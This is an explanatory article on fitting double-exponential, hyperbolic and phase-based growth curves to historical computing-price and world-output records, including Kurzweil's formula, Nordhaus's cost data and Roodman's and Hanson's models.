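# Double-exponential curves fitted to historical performance data, and the jumps they can hide

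## What a double-exponential curve is and what counts as a jump

A double-exponential curve describes a quantity whose percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. Forecasters fit such curves to long records of technological performance, such as the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and extend them to predict later performance. Another analyst can often read the same record as steady growth with a few sudden jumps. Growth that follows the double-exponential curve should keep speeding up on a predictable schedule, while steady growth with occasional jumps should continue at its usual pace until the next jump, and a fitted curve can't predict when that will happen.

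The choice of trend curve can change how many jumps a record appears to contain. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that collects historical cases of abrupt technological progress, examined the size of the Royal Navy's largest class of battleship from 1637 to 1876. Against a linear or exponential trend, the tonnage record contains eleven jumps and the displacement record six, each between ten and one hundred years ahead of the trend. Neither record contains a jump of more than ten years when the trend is a suitable hyperbola.

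In trend extrapolation, forecasters fit a curve to past data and then extend it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note in their review of the method, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, that its success depends on selecting a suitable curve. A close fit to the past is a poor guide to which curve is suitable. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) fitted four kinds of curve to six records of information technology, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. The four curves lie close together within the period of the data but are far apart a few decades beyond it.

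### The curve families

In the equations below, y is performance, t is time in years, and log and ln both mean the natural logarithm. The growth rate is the slope of log y over time, which is the steepness of the curve when y is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate. Transistor counts on computer chips have doubled about every two years for more than half a century, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023). That is a growth rate of 0.35, or an increase of 41% a year, and the counts lie near a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

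| Curve family | Equation | Plain meaning | On a logarithmic axis | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | The same amount arrives every year | Bends over and flattens | Lengthens; each doubling takes twice as long as the one before |
| Exponential | log y = a + bt | The same percentage arrives every year | Straight line | Constant, ln 2 / b |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | log y = a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises by the same amount every year | Upward-curving parabola | Shrinks, ln 2 / (b + 2ct) |
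| Double exponential | log y = a + exp(b + ct) | The growth rate rises by the same percentage every year | Exponential curve | Shrinks by a constant percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | y = A / (T − t)^k | The growth rate rises without limit as date T approaches | Steepens to a vertical line at T | Shrinks by a constant amount a year, to zero at T |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m))) | Growth slows as performance nears a ceiling K | Nearly straight, then bends to horizontal | Starts near ln 2 / r and lengthens; no doubling remains above K/2 |
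| Piecewise exponential | log y = a + bt up to date τ, then a new slope | The growth rate changes at a break date | Straight segments with a kink | Constant within each segment |

The constants a, b and c differ from row to row, and c is positive in both accelerating curves that contain it. "Double exponential" is also the name of a probability distribution and of a smoothing method for time series, both unrelated to the curve in the table.

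The growth rate of the double exponential follows from its equation in one step. Differentiate log y = a + exp(b + ct) with respect to t. The constant a drops out, and the chain rule gives

growth rate = c · exp(b + ct)

doubling time = ln 2 / [c · exp(b + ct)]

Each year the growth rate rises by a factor of exp(c) and the doubling time falls by the same factor. Suppose c is 0.02 and exp(b) is 5. At t = 0 the growth rate is 0.10 and the doubling time is 6.9 years. The doubling time falls to 3.4 years after 35 years, 1.7 years after 70, and about eleven months after a century. These are instantaneous values. Because the growth rate keeps rising, the first doubling takes 6.5 years rather than 6.9. Over the century, performance rises roughly 75-trillion-fold, compared with 22,000-fold at a constant growth rate of 0.10. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed this form for the history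 of computing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

Over a short record, the double exponential is hard to distinguish from the curves next to it in the table. The first terms of the series for exp(ct) are 1 + ct + c²t²/2, which is a quadratic, so the two curves nearly coincide over any span that is short compared with 1/c, which is 50 years in the example.

A double exponential eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite on every date, whereas hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The double exponential follows the rule growth rate = c(log y − a), where y is the level of performance already reached, so every doubling of performance adds the same amount, c · ln 2, to the growth rate. Under a hyperbola with k = 1, every doubling of performance doubles the growth rate, and this stronger feedback carries the equation to infinity at a finite date. *The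 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) gives a general test. If performance A grows at speed f(A), a small step dA takes time dA/f(A), and the sum of these times from the starting level to infinity is the time the curve needs to reach infinity. For f(A) = A² the sum is finite, so the curve has a vertical asymptote. For f(A) = A log A, which produces a double exponential, the sum grows without bound, so the curve has no vertical asymptote.

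The double exponential only narrowly avoids an asymptote. Ord shows that raising the logarithm to any power even slightly above one brings the asymptote back. Nobody expects a real technology to reach infinity, and Ord treats the asymptote as a sign that the equation must stop matching reality before the date at which it occurs. Choosing the hyperbola therefore commits a forecaster to a break in the trend before that date, while choosing the double exponential does not.

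The logistic curve has the opposite problem, because its early stretch is almost exactly exponential and doesn't visibly show the ceiling. Its growth rate is r(1 − y/K), which stays close to r while y is a small fraction of K. On an ordinary axis the curve has an inflection point, where yearly gains begin to fall and performance is half the ceiling. There is a current dispute about where this point lies for AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time, and found that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Taken literally, that fit puts the ceiling at only twice the curve's level on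 that day, a strong prediction that can be tested against later models.

### Level jumps, slope breaks and smooth acceleration

In ordinary speech, "jump" covers several patterns that call for different forecasts. The rows below show an invented technology that scores 100 in year 0 and at first improves by 10% a year. In the first row, performance triples in year 3 on top of the usual gain, then goes back to growing by 10% a year. In the second, growth rises to 40% a year from year 3 onward, without a sudden jump in the level. In the third, the growth rate is multiplied by 1.4 each year (10%, 14%, 19.6% and so on), which is a double exponential in yearly steps.

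| Pattern | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 100 | 110 | 121 | 399 | 439 | 483 | 531 | 778 |
| Slope break | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 186 | 261 | 365 | 1,403 |
| Smooth acceleration | 100 | 110 | 125 | 150 | 191 | 265 | 407 | 11,121 |

The level jump is easy to see in year 3. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by how many years the new score is ahead of the old trend, which here is about eleven and a half. The slope break and the smooth acceleration are much harder to tell apart at first. They differ by less than 3% in years 4 and 5, well within the measurement error of most historical data, but by a factor of eight by year 10.

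Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether a new law changed a death rate, and their standard equation keeps the two kinds of break apart. In the version that Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, applied to 190 published datasets, with log performance as the outcome, it reads

log y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + ε

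Here T is the date of the break, D is 0 before that date and 1 from then on, and ε is the error. The coefficient β₂ measures the level jump and β₃ the slope break. For the first row of the table, β₂ is ln 3, or 1.10, and β₃ is zero. For the second row, β₂ is zero and β₃ is 0.24, the difference between ln 1.4 and ln 1.1. A record can also contain both a level jump and a slope break. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) describes this pattern and several others.

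Because the last term uses (t − T), β₂ is the gap between the two lines at the break. The 2016 tutorial printed that term with t alone, which makes β₂ the gap at year 0, where the second line has no data. A 2020 corrigendum replaced t with (t − T) because the original could mislead readers about what the coefficients mean. For the slope-break row, the uncorrected equation gives a β₂ of −0.72, which an unwary reader would take for a halving of performance in a year when performance rose.

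Real records contain both level jumps and slope breaks, and some of these are downward. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes two examples. Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004, which was a slope break with no fall in level. The price of a gigabyte of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. The price then rose for a while and afterwards stayed comparatively flat, so storage per dollar had both a downward level jump and a slope break.

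Nagy and colleagues fitted a piecewise exponential without the β₂ term. They estimated the break date from the data and required the two segments to meet there, so their curve can represent a change in growth rate but not a sudden rise in level. A good fit with such a curve therefore provides little evidence about whether the record contains level jumps.

### Residuals and record series

Analysts look for jumps in the residuals, the gaps between the data points and the fitted curve. On a logarithmic scale, a residual is log y (observed) minus log y (fitted), so a residual of 0.69 means that the point is twice as high as the curve, and −0.69 means that it is half as high. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the level-jump row, years 0 to 6, leaves residuals of −0.39 in year 2 and +0.47 in year 3. The year 3 point is therefore only 1.6 times as high as the line, although performance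 had just risen to three times its old trend. The jump made the line steeper, so its slope corresponds to growth of 39% a year, although the hypothetical technology never grew at that rate.

The fit also depends on the scale used to measure residuals. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of task length, so a 10% miss counts the same for an early model as for a late one. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple logistic curve to task length itself. With squared errors, a 10% miss on a 100-minute task length then counts ten thousand times as much as a 10% miss on a one-minute length, so the shape of the curve depends largely on the last few models. Some of the disagreement between the two fits may come from this choice of scale rather than from the curve families.

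Standard methods also assume that residuals are independent, so that a point above the curve doesn't help predict whether the next one will be. Nagy and colleagues found that this assumption failed for straight-line fits to their six records. They replaced it with a model in which the correlation between residuals decays exponentially as the time between them grows. This change is sensible, but it makes jumps harder to detect, because a level jump leaves a long run of points above the old trend, and correlated noise can produce such runs too.

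Many of the datasets in this field are record series, which keep only the points that beat every earlier point. Nagy and colleagues point out that this is practical when archives are incomplete, because one need only track the best machine of each period. However, a running record stays flat until something beats it and then rises at once to the new value, so its graph has steps whatever process produced the data.

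A record series can rise in steps even without an underlying trend. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) reviews the mathematics for independent random draws from one unchanging distribution. The chance that the kth draw sets a record is exactly 1/k, because each of the first k draws is equally likely to be the largest. The expected number of records among N draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 5.2 for a hundred draws. A hundred such measurements of a technology that never improved would on average yield a record series of about five points, each higher than the last. These exact figures do not apply to real technologies, whose successive results build on one another, but their records also rise in steps.

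A step in a record series is therefore evidence of a level jump only if it is larger than the trend predicts for the time that has passed. If a field's laboratories improve performance by 40% a year and it releases a new product every three years, each product will beat its predecessor by a factor of 2.7, which is exactly on trend. A product released on the same schedule that beat its predecessor by a factor of 8 would be a level jump, about three years ahead of the trend.

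## The case for one smooth, accelerating curve

On this view, a technology improves through one long process, and individual inventions are only points along its curve. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upward on a logarithmic axis. Kurzweil estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

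Kurzweil calls each technology a paradigm and accepts that any single one follows an S-shaped curve like the logistic. He argues that as one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over, and the whole sequence keeps accelerating. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is the fifth paradigm in this history, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019.

The essay includes a fitted formula. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it reads

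log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This is a true double exponential, with c = 0.0122. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. The growth rate takes 57 years to double, much longer than the decade that the same essay gives for a doubling of the overall rate of technical progress.

### Knowledge that feeds its own growth

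Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to feedback. In his contribution to Edge's collection *What's Your Law?* (2004), he pointed out that engineers designed the first computers on paper, but later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next generation. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts this feedback into equations. In these equations, V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

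The simplest model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge then grows at the constant relative rate c₁c₂, so this kind of feedback produces only an ordinary exponential, W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t).

To get a double exponential, Kurzweil adds the resources that society spends on computation, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

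N = c₃ exp(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV, so dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially at the rate c₄. Integrating gives ln W = constant + (c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t), and V follows the same curve. The 2001 essay contains an earlier version of this derivation with an algebra error. Its solution has t² in the exponent, so its logarithm is quadratic in t, although Kurzweil called it a double exponential.

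All the acceleration in this model comes from growth in spending, which the model doesn't explain. If the model is right, the constant c in the fitted curve should equal c₄, the growth rate of spending, so spending should have grown by 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. The appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would imply roughly $300 billion a year a century earlier, before electronic computers existed. The double exponential may still describe the data, but this mechanism can't be the reason unless extra spending has strongly diminishing returns, which Kurzweil's equations leave out.

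The appendix also covers rules in which the growth of knowledge depends only on knowledge itself. The table sets most of the constants to 1, and K depends on the starting level.

| Rule | Solution | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| dW/dt = W | W = K exp(t) | Exponential |
| dW/dt = W + W ln W | W = exp(K exp(t) − 1) | Double exponential |
| dW/dt = W^a, with a > 1 | W proportional to 1/(T − t)^(1/(a−1)) | Infinite at date T |
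| dW/dt = C^W, with C > 1 | W = −ln(1 − t ln C) / ln C | Infinite at t = 1/ln C |

Kurzweil gives two reasons for rejecting growth rules that reach infinity at a finite date (a finite-time singularity). First, infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. This is a weak reason to prefer the double exponential, which also passes any fixed physical limit, only later. Second, the trends to date match a double exponential, although Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish it from a hyperbola using their records.

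Kurzweil supports the W ln W term with an analogy to networks. Bob Metcalfe proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because doubling the size of the Internet does not double its value to each user. If the value to each user grows only as log n, the whole network's value grows as n log n. Applied to knowledge, Metcalfe's rule gives dW/dt = W² and a singularity, while Kurzweil's gives a double exponential. The forecast therefore depends on how strongly each new piece of knowledge combines with the old ones, which the appendix does not measure.

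### A hyperbola from record-breaking innovations

In the appendix to their paper, Nagy and colleagues derive smooth acceleration without any feedback from knowledge. They treat the arrival time of each record-breaking innovation as random. F(t) is the probability that the innovation has arrived by date t, and the unit cost, 1/y, depends on the date only through F.

They then assume that the cost falls as F rises, that it is never negative, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probability that two independent technologies have both arrived is the product of their separate probabilities. The cost function must therefore turn products into sums, and apart from a constant multiplier only the logarithm does so:

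1/y = −log F(t)

An innovation that was unlikely to have arrived by its date is expensive, and one that was nearly certain to have arrived is cheap.

The next step gives F a shape. Suppose that an innovation needs many separate components, such as a new material, a manufacturing process and a circuit design, and arrives only when the last of them is ready. Its arrival time is then the maximum of many random times. For most common distributions, the maximum of a large number of sufficiently independent draws approximately follows a generalised extreme value distribution:

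F(t) = exp{−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ)}

Substituting this into the cost equation gives

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The constants α and β set the position and speed of the curve, and λ sets its type. If λ is negative, y follows a hyperbola with a singularity. As λ approaches zero, y approaches an exponential. If λ is positive, y grows more slowly than an exponential. The doubling time changes by λ ln 2 years per year, so with λ = −0.1 it shrinks by about 25 days every year. Nagy and colleagues estimated a negative λ for all six of their records.

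This derivation shows how a hyperbola could arise from many independent pieces of work, but it doesn't show that we should expect one. A negative λ corresponds to completion times with a latest possible date, which is the date of the singularity, and the derivation gives no reason why engineering problems should have such a deadline. If the distribution of completion times has a thin but endless tail, as a normal distribution does, then λ = 0 and growth is an ordinary exponential. The smoothness is also partly assumed, because the model makes cost a function of a probability, which rises without steps for these distributions. The double exponential doesn't belong to this family, so the two theories of smooth acceleration predict different curves.

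### Why holders treat a jump as noise

A more general argument for smoothness is that variations in the gains from many innovations tend to average out. Kurzweil notes that independent innovations multiply one another's effects, so a better transistor design, tighter wiring and a faster algorithm each raise performance by their own factor. On a logarithmic scale, these gains add. If the gains are independent and each has a standard deviation equal to its average, the total from four innovations typically differs from its expected value by 50%, while the total from a hundred differs by 10%. The averaging works much less well if one innovation supplies most of the gain or if many depend on the same breakthrough.

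Competition can also keep progress close to a trend. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions from Moore's law became production goals for the semiconductor industry, which reinforced the law. A company that falls behind these goals has a reason to spend more, and one far ahead of its rivals can safely delay its next product. But a shared target explains steady growth better than acceleration. Mollick also doubted that the law had performed as well as its reputation suggests.

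A third source of continuity is the replacement of old technologies by new ones. Suppose the established technology scores 100 and improves by 10% a year, while a newcomer scores 50 and improves by 40% a year. The newcomer takes the lead after 2.9 years. The two are equal at that point, so the best available performance doesn't jump, although its growth rate rises from 10% to 40%. Performance jumps only if the newcomer enters the market well ahead. Over a long period, a chain of such replacements looks like smooth acceleration, provided that each technology improves faster than the one before and arrives in time, but the argument doesn't guarantee either condition.

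On this view, a jump in one product or measure is often an artifact of what the analyst chose to count. Intel's Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and the second version, released a couple of months later, had 19 million. The extra transistors were fast memory, which Intel had until then kept on separate chips. Transistors per processor rose 2.5-fold within months, but the performance of a whole computer need not have risen nearly as much.

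The noise interpretation can also be tested. In his 2005 appendix, Kurzweil treats even the Great Depression as a weak cycle around exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. If a jump in performance is noise, later points should likewise return to the old curve. If they stay above it by the same multiple, the jump was a lasting change in level, and a forecaster who dismissed it would underestimate performance for years.

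### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's defence

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that even the fifth paradigm had never followed a regular exponential. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The speed ratings of Intel's processors stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982.

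Tuomi also pointed out that analysts have a lot of freedom in choosing the date for each point. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but judging by the number shipped, it was probably cheapest to produce in about 1983. Most charts of Moore's law don't specify which kind of date they use, and an analyst who can shift points by several years can make many irregular records look straight.

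Another objection concerned Kurzweil's list of machines, which includes Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. The economist William Nordhaus notes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that nobody built this machine in Babbage's lifetime. Its speed and cost are therefore estimates based on a design. Points near the start of a record strongly influence the curvature of the fit, so a hypothetical machine is a poor choice for one of them.

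Tuomi's evidence on prices is the most directly relevant to Kurzweil's measure. Economists adjust computer prices for quality by counting a better machine at an unchanged price as a price cut. Tuomi cites estimates by Ernst Berndt and colleagues that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by about 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994, and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converted these rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months and concluded that the cost of computing had never halved every 18 months.

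That conversion is mistaken. The figures of 50, 28 and 24 months are doubling times for growth of 18%, 34% and 41% a year. A price that falls at those rates halves in about 42, 20 and 16 months. The estimates therefore showed strong acceleration, with prices halving slightly faster than every 18 months by the late 1990s. They are not conclusive, because another method that Tuomi cites gave a decline of only 17% a year for 1995 to 2000, a halving time of about 45 months.

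Kurzweil's defence is that his claim was about computing speed per unit of cost, not transistors. His essay proposes this as the right measure because it captures every kind of improvement at once. He also appeals to the size of the total gain. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared the IBM 7094 that students shared at MIT with the computer in a mobile phone. The phone's computer was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, which is a billion-fold gain in computation per dollar.

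A gain that large over roughly four decades requires an average doubling time of about a year and a half, so the irregularities Tuomi describes do not refute rapid exponential growth over the long run. But a smooth double exponential, a simple exponential and a series of large jumps could all pass through the same start and end points, so the exchange gives little support to the idea that the growth Kurzweil describes was smooth.

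The acceleration of the 1990s may also have had a specific cause. *Moore's law and the economics of semiconductor price trends* (2003) links it to changes in how the semiconductor industry organised its research and development. A one-time reorganisation can raise the growth rate for a while, but it is no reason to expect the rate to keep rising.

### Computing per dollar since 2001

Data from after 2001 provide a test of Kurzweil's formula, because they did not exist when he fitted it. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, estimated the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. After adjusting for inflation, this average rose by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). The table compares this estimate with the desktop estimates and the value of Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

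| Period | What the estimate covers | Measured doubling time | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | Desktop computers, quality per dollar | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1989–1994 | Desktop computers, quality per dollar | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 1994–1999 | Desktop computers, quality per dollar | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips, performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

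The two measures are not strictly comparable, since a desktop computer includes a disk drive and a display. Still, the measured pace matched the formula in the late 1990s, shortly before Kurzweil published it, but was only about half as fast as the formula by 2025. The formula gives a doubling time of 1.7 years around 1970.

A longer comparison gives the same result. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016. The formula gives a gain of about 770-fold over those nine years. Epoch AI's measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a switch to less precise numbers does not count as progress. Counting every operation equally would add at most a factor of four for a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, raising the gain to only about 150-fold.

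Other measures of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, don't show the missing acceleration either. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. The 2.07-year figure lies within the newer estimate's confidence interval, so the difference between those two estimates is weak evidence of any speed-up. Numerical precision matters here too. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed with 32-bit numbers, and notes that modern AI training usually runs faster with less precise ones.

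Recent data support the view that some apparent jumps are noise. Average performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. But the first Blackwell chip in the data, the GB200, offered 2.1 times as much performance per dollar in late 2024 as the H100 had in early 2023. Growth of 49% a year gives a factor of 2.0 over the same seven quarters, so the new chip was almost exactly on trend, although that trend is a plain exponential rather than an accelerating curve.

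Kurzweil's forecasts for specific years show how much the missing acceleration matters. In his 2001 essay, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain, around 2023. At the end of 2025, the average AI chip delivered 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. With 8-bit numbers, that is about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of the forecast. Inflation explains only a small part of the gap, because the shortfall is still about sixty-fold if the $1,000 is in 2001 dollars. Kurzweil wrote that a factor of 100 would shift the predicted dates by only about six years, and by less later in the century, but at 49% annual growth a factor of 100 takes more than eleven years.

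In the 2009 interview, Kurzweil predicted another billion-fold gain in computation per dollar within 25 years. That would require a doubling every ten months until 2034, whereas growth of 49% a year would produce about a 21,000-fold gain over the same period. If computation per dollar also grew by an average of 49% a year from 2009 to 2025, it would have to double every five months from 2025 to 2034 to meet the forecast.

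## The case for separate growth phases with breaks between them

Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly since 2001 than Kurzweil's formula predicted. One explanation is that the late 1990s were a fast phase that later ended, rather than part of a permanently steepening curve. In this view, growth stays at roughly the same rate for decades or centuries, then changes to another rate within a short time. An accelerating curve fitted across several phases averages over them, so the growth rate it gives for a particular date may never have occurred.

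### Computing before and after 1945

Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* covers 253 devices, from arithmetic by hand to personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus measured each device's speed on standard tasks relative to manual arithmetic, then used these speeds to work out the cost of a calculation, including operating costs. He fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of this cost, allowing the slope to change every ten years from 1945.

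| Period | Fall in cost per calculation, logarithmic rate per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

Under a double exponential, the rate should rise from each row to the next. Instead, it jumped in 1945, drifted down for three decades and jumped again in 1985. Only those two changes of slope are statistically clear, and the rate before 1945 is indistinguishable from zero. The simplest reading is therefore three phases: almost no progress until the mid-1940s, a fall of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980, and a fall of 64% a year after that. A Chow test, which compares one line through a whole record with separate lines before and after a candidate date, put the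 first break at 1944 but could not distinguish that year from the years around it.

Averaging across the first break gives a misleading rate. The slopes in the table imply that the cost of a calculation fell by an average of about 6% a year between 1910 and 1950, but it fell by less than 1% a year for the first 35 of those years and by 45% a year for the last five.

Nordhaus had no single test that could rank both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he chained several together. He used addition time up to about 1944 and other measures after that. This change of measure coincides with the break but probably did not create it, because performance measured by addition time alone grew at nearly the same pace as his index from 1900 to 1978. The acceleration of 1985 also came close to a change of measure, but the comparison with addition time ends too early to check whether that change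 created it.

The data from before 1945 are crude. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates of early machines' performance differ by as much as a factor of three. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing per dollar improved about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945, while Nordhaus's slope implies an improvement of about 30%. Errors of a factor of three are too small to explain that gap. Part of it may come from operating costs, which Kurzweil's measure leaves out. A calculator that needs a clerk to operate it remains expensive to use even if the machine is cheap.

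The break in the 1940s has an obvious cause, the move from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. But the growth rate did not clearly rise when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, or when microprocessors replaced separate transistors. Growth did accelerate in 1985, while the basic technology stayed the same. Nordhaus notes that the gains from about the mid-1970s to the mid-2000s came from improving a 1946 computer design and the descendants of a 1971 Intel chip. Growth phases in computing therefore don't match Kurzweil's paradigms.

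### World output as a hyperbola

The fullest debate between smooth acceleration and separate phases concerns the world economy. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted 2,000 years of world population to an equation in which growth depends on size. As Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes it, with y as population or output,

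dy/dt = s · y^(1+B), so growth rate = s · y^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the solution is a hyperbola:

y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

Von Foerster's team put the date of infinite population at Friday 13 November 2026. World population has not followed their curve. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The usual explanation for a positive B is that more people produce more ideas, and more ideas allow the world to feed more people. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built this feedback into a model that assumed income per person stayed at subsistence level. Kremer fitted the model to population estimates going back a million years and obtained a B of 1.22. The model was adapted from one the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. The solutions of Lee's model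 are double exponentials, which remain finite at every date. Kremer's changes brought back growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applied the equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His version adds continuous random shocks, so it generates a range of possible histories rather than one curve. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by 46%. The median year in which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. On suitable axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like what Roodman calls "gentle ripples" around a straight line.

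This close fit uses data from the whole period, including the industrial revolution. Roodman therefore ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data up to 1700 and simulating forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated the test for later dates, each time fitting the model to the data up to the previous date. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, although the data used to fit the model now included early industrial growth. If the model were right, the chance of three results in a row above the 90th percentile anywhere among the 14 dates tested would be about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

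Since 1990 the model has erred in the other direction, with four low results. A plain hyperbola with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World product actually grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. If growth had jumped to a new rate and then stayed near it, one would expect a smooth curve to run too low for a century and then too high for the following decades.

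Another check is to extrapolate the hyperbola from different eras, which should all give the same date for infinity. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth between the years 0 and 500 points to a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 to around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 to the late twentieth century. This disagreement is only weak evidence against the hyperbola. The time left until infinity is 1/(B × growth rate), which is about 1,800 years when growth is 0.1% a year, so a 10% error in that rate shifts the date by almost two centuries.

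### World output as a sequence of exponential modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled the same history without any feedback from size to growth. World product is a sum of exponentials that were all present from the start:

y = A₁exp(g₁t) + A₂exp(g₂t) + A₃exp(g₃t) + A₄exp(g₄t)

The growth rate of this sum is the average of the four terms' growth rates, weighted by each term's share of output. As a fast-growing term gains share, the total's growth rate rises, even though each term's own rate stays constant. Hanson fitted the sum to 54 estimates of world product since two million BCE.

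| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 |

The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson could not identify a real economic mode with a doubling time of 58 years. The 58-year mode seemed to smooth the transition from farming to industry, which is slower than a simple sum allows.

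Hanson's preferred model drops this mode and combines each old economy x with its successor y by a different rule, known as constant elasticity of substitution:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum. A larger a means the new economy replaces the old one, so the transition is sharper, while a smaller a means they support each other, so it is more gradual. The growth rate of C is again a weighted average of the two rates. The weight on the new mode, y^a/(x^a + y^a), follows an S-curve over time, and this weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 4.4/(a × the difference between the growth rates) years. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. With these values, the change to farming takes about 2,400 years, which is short compared with the hunting era, and the change to industry takes about 430 years.

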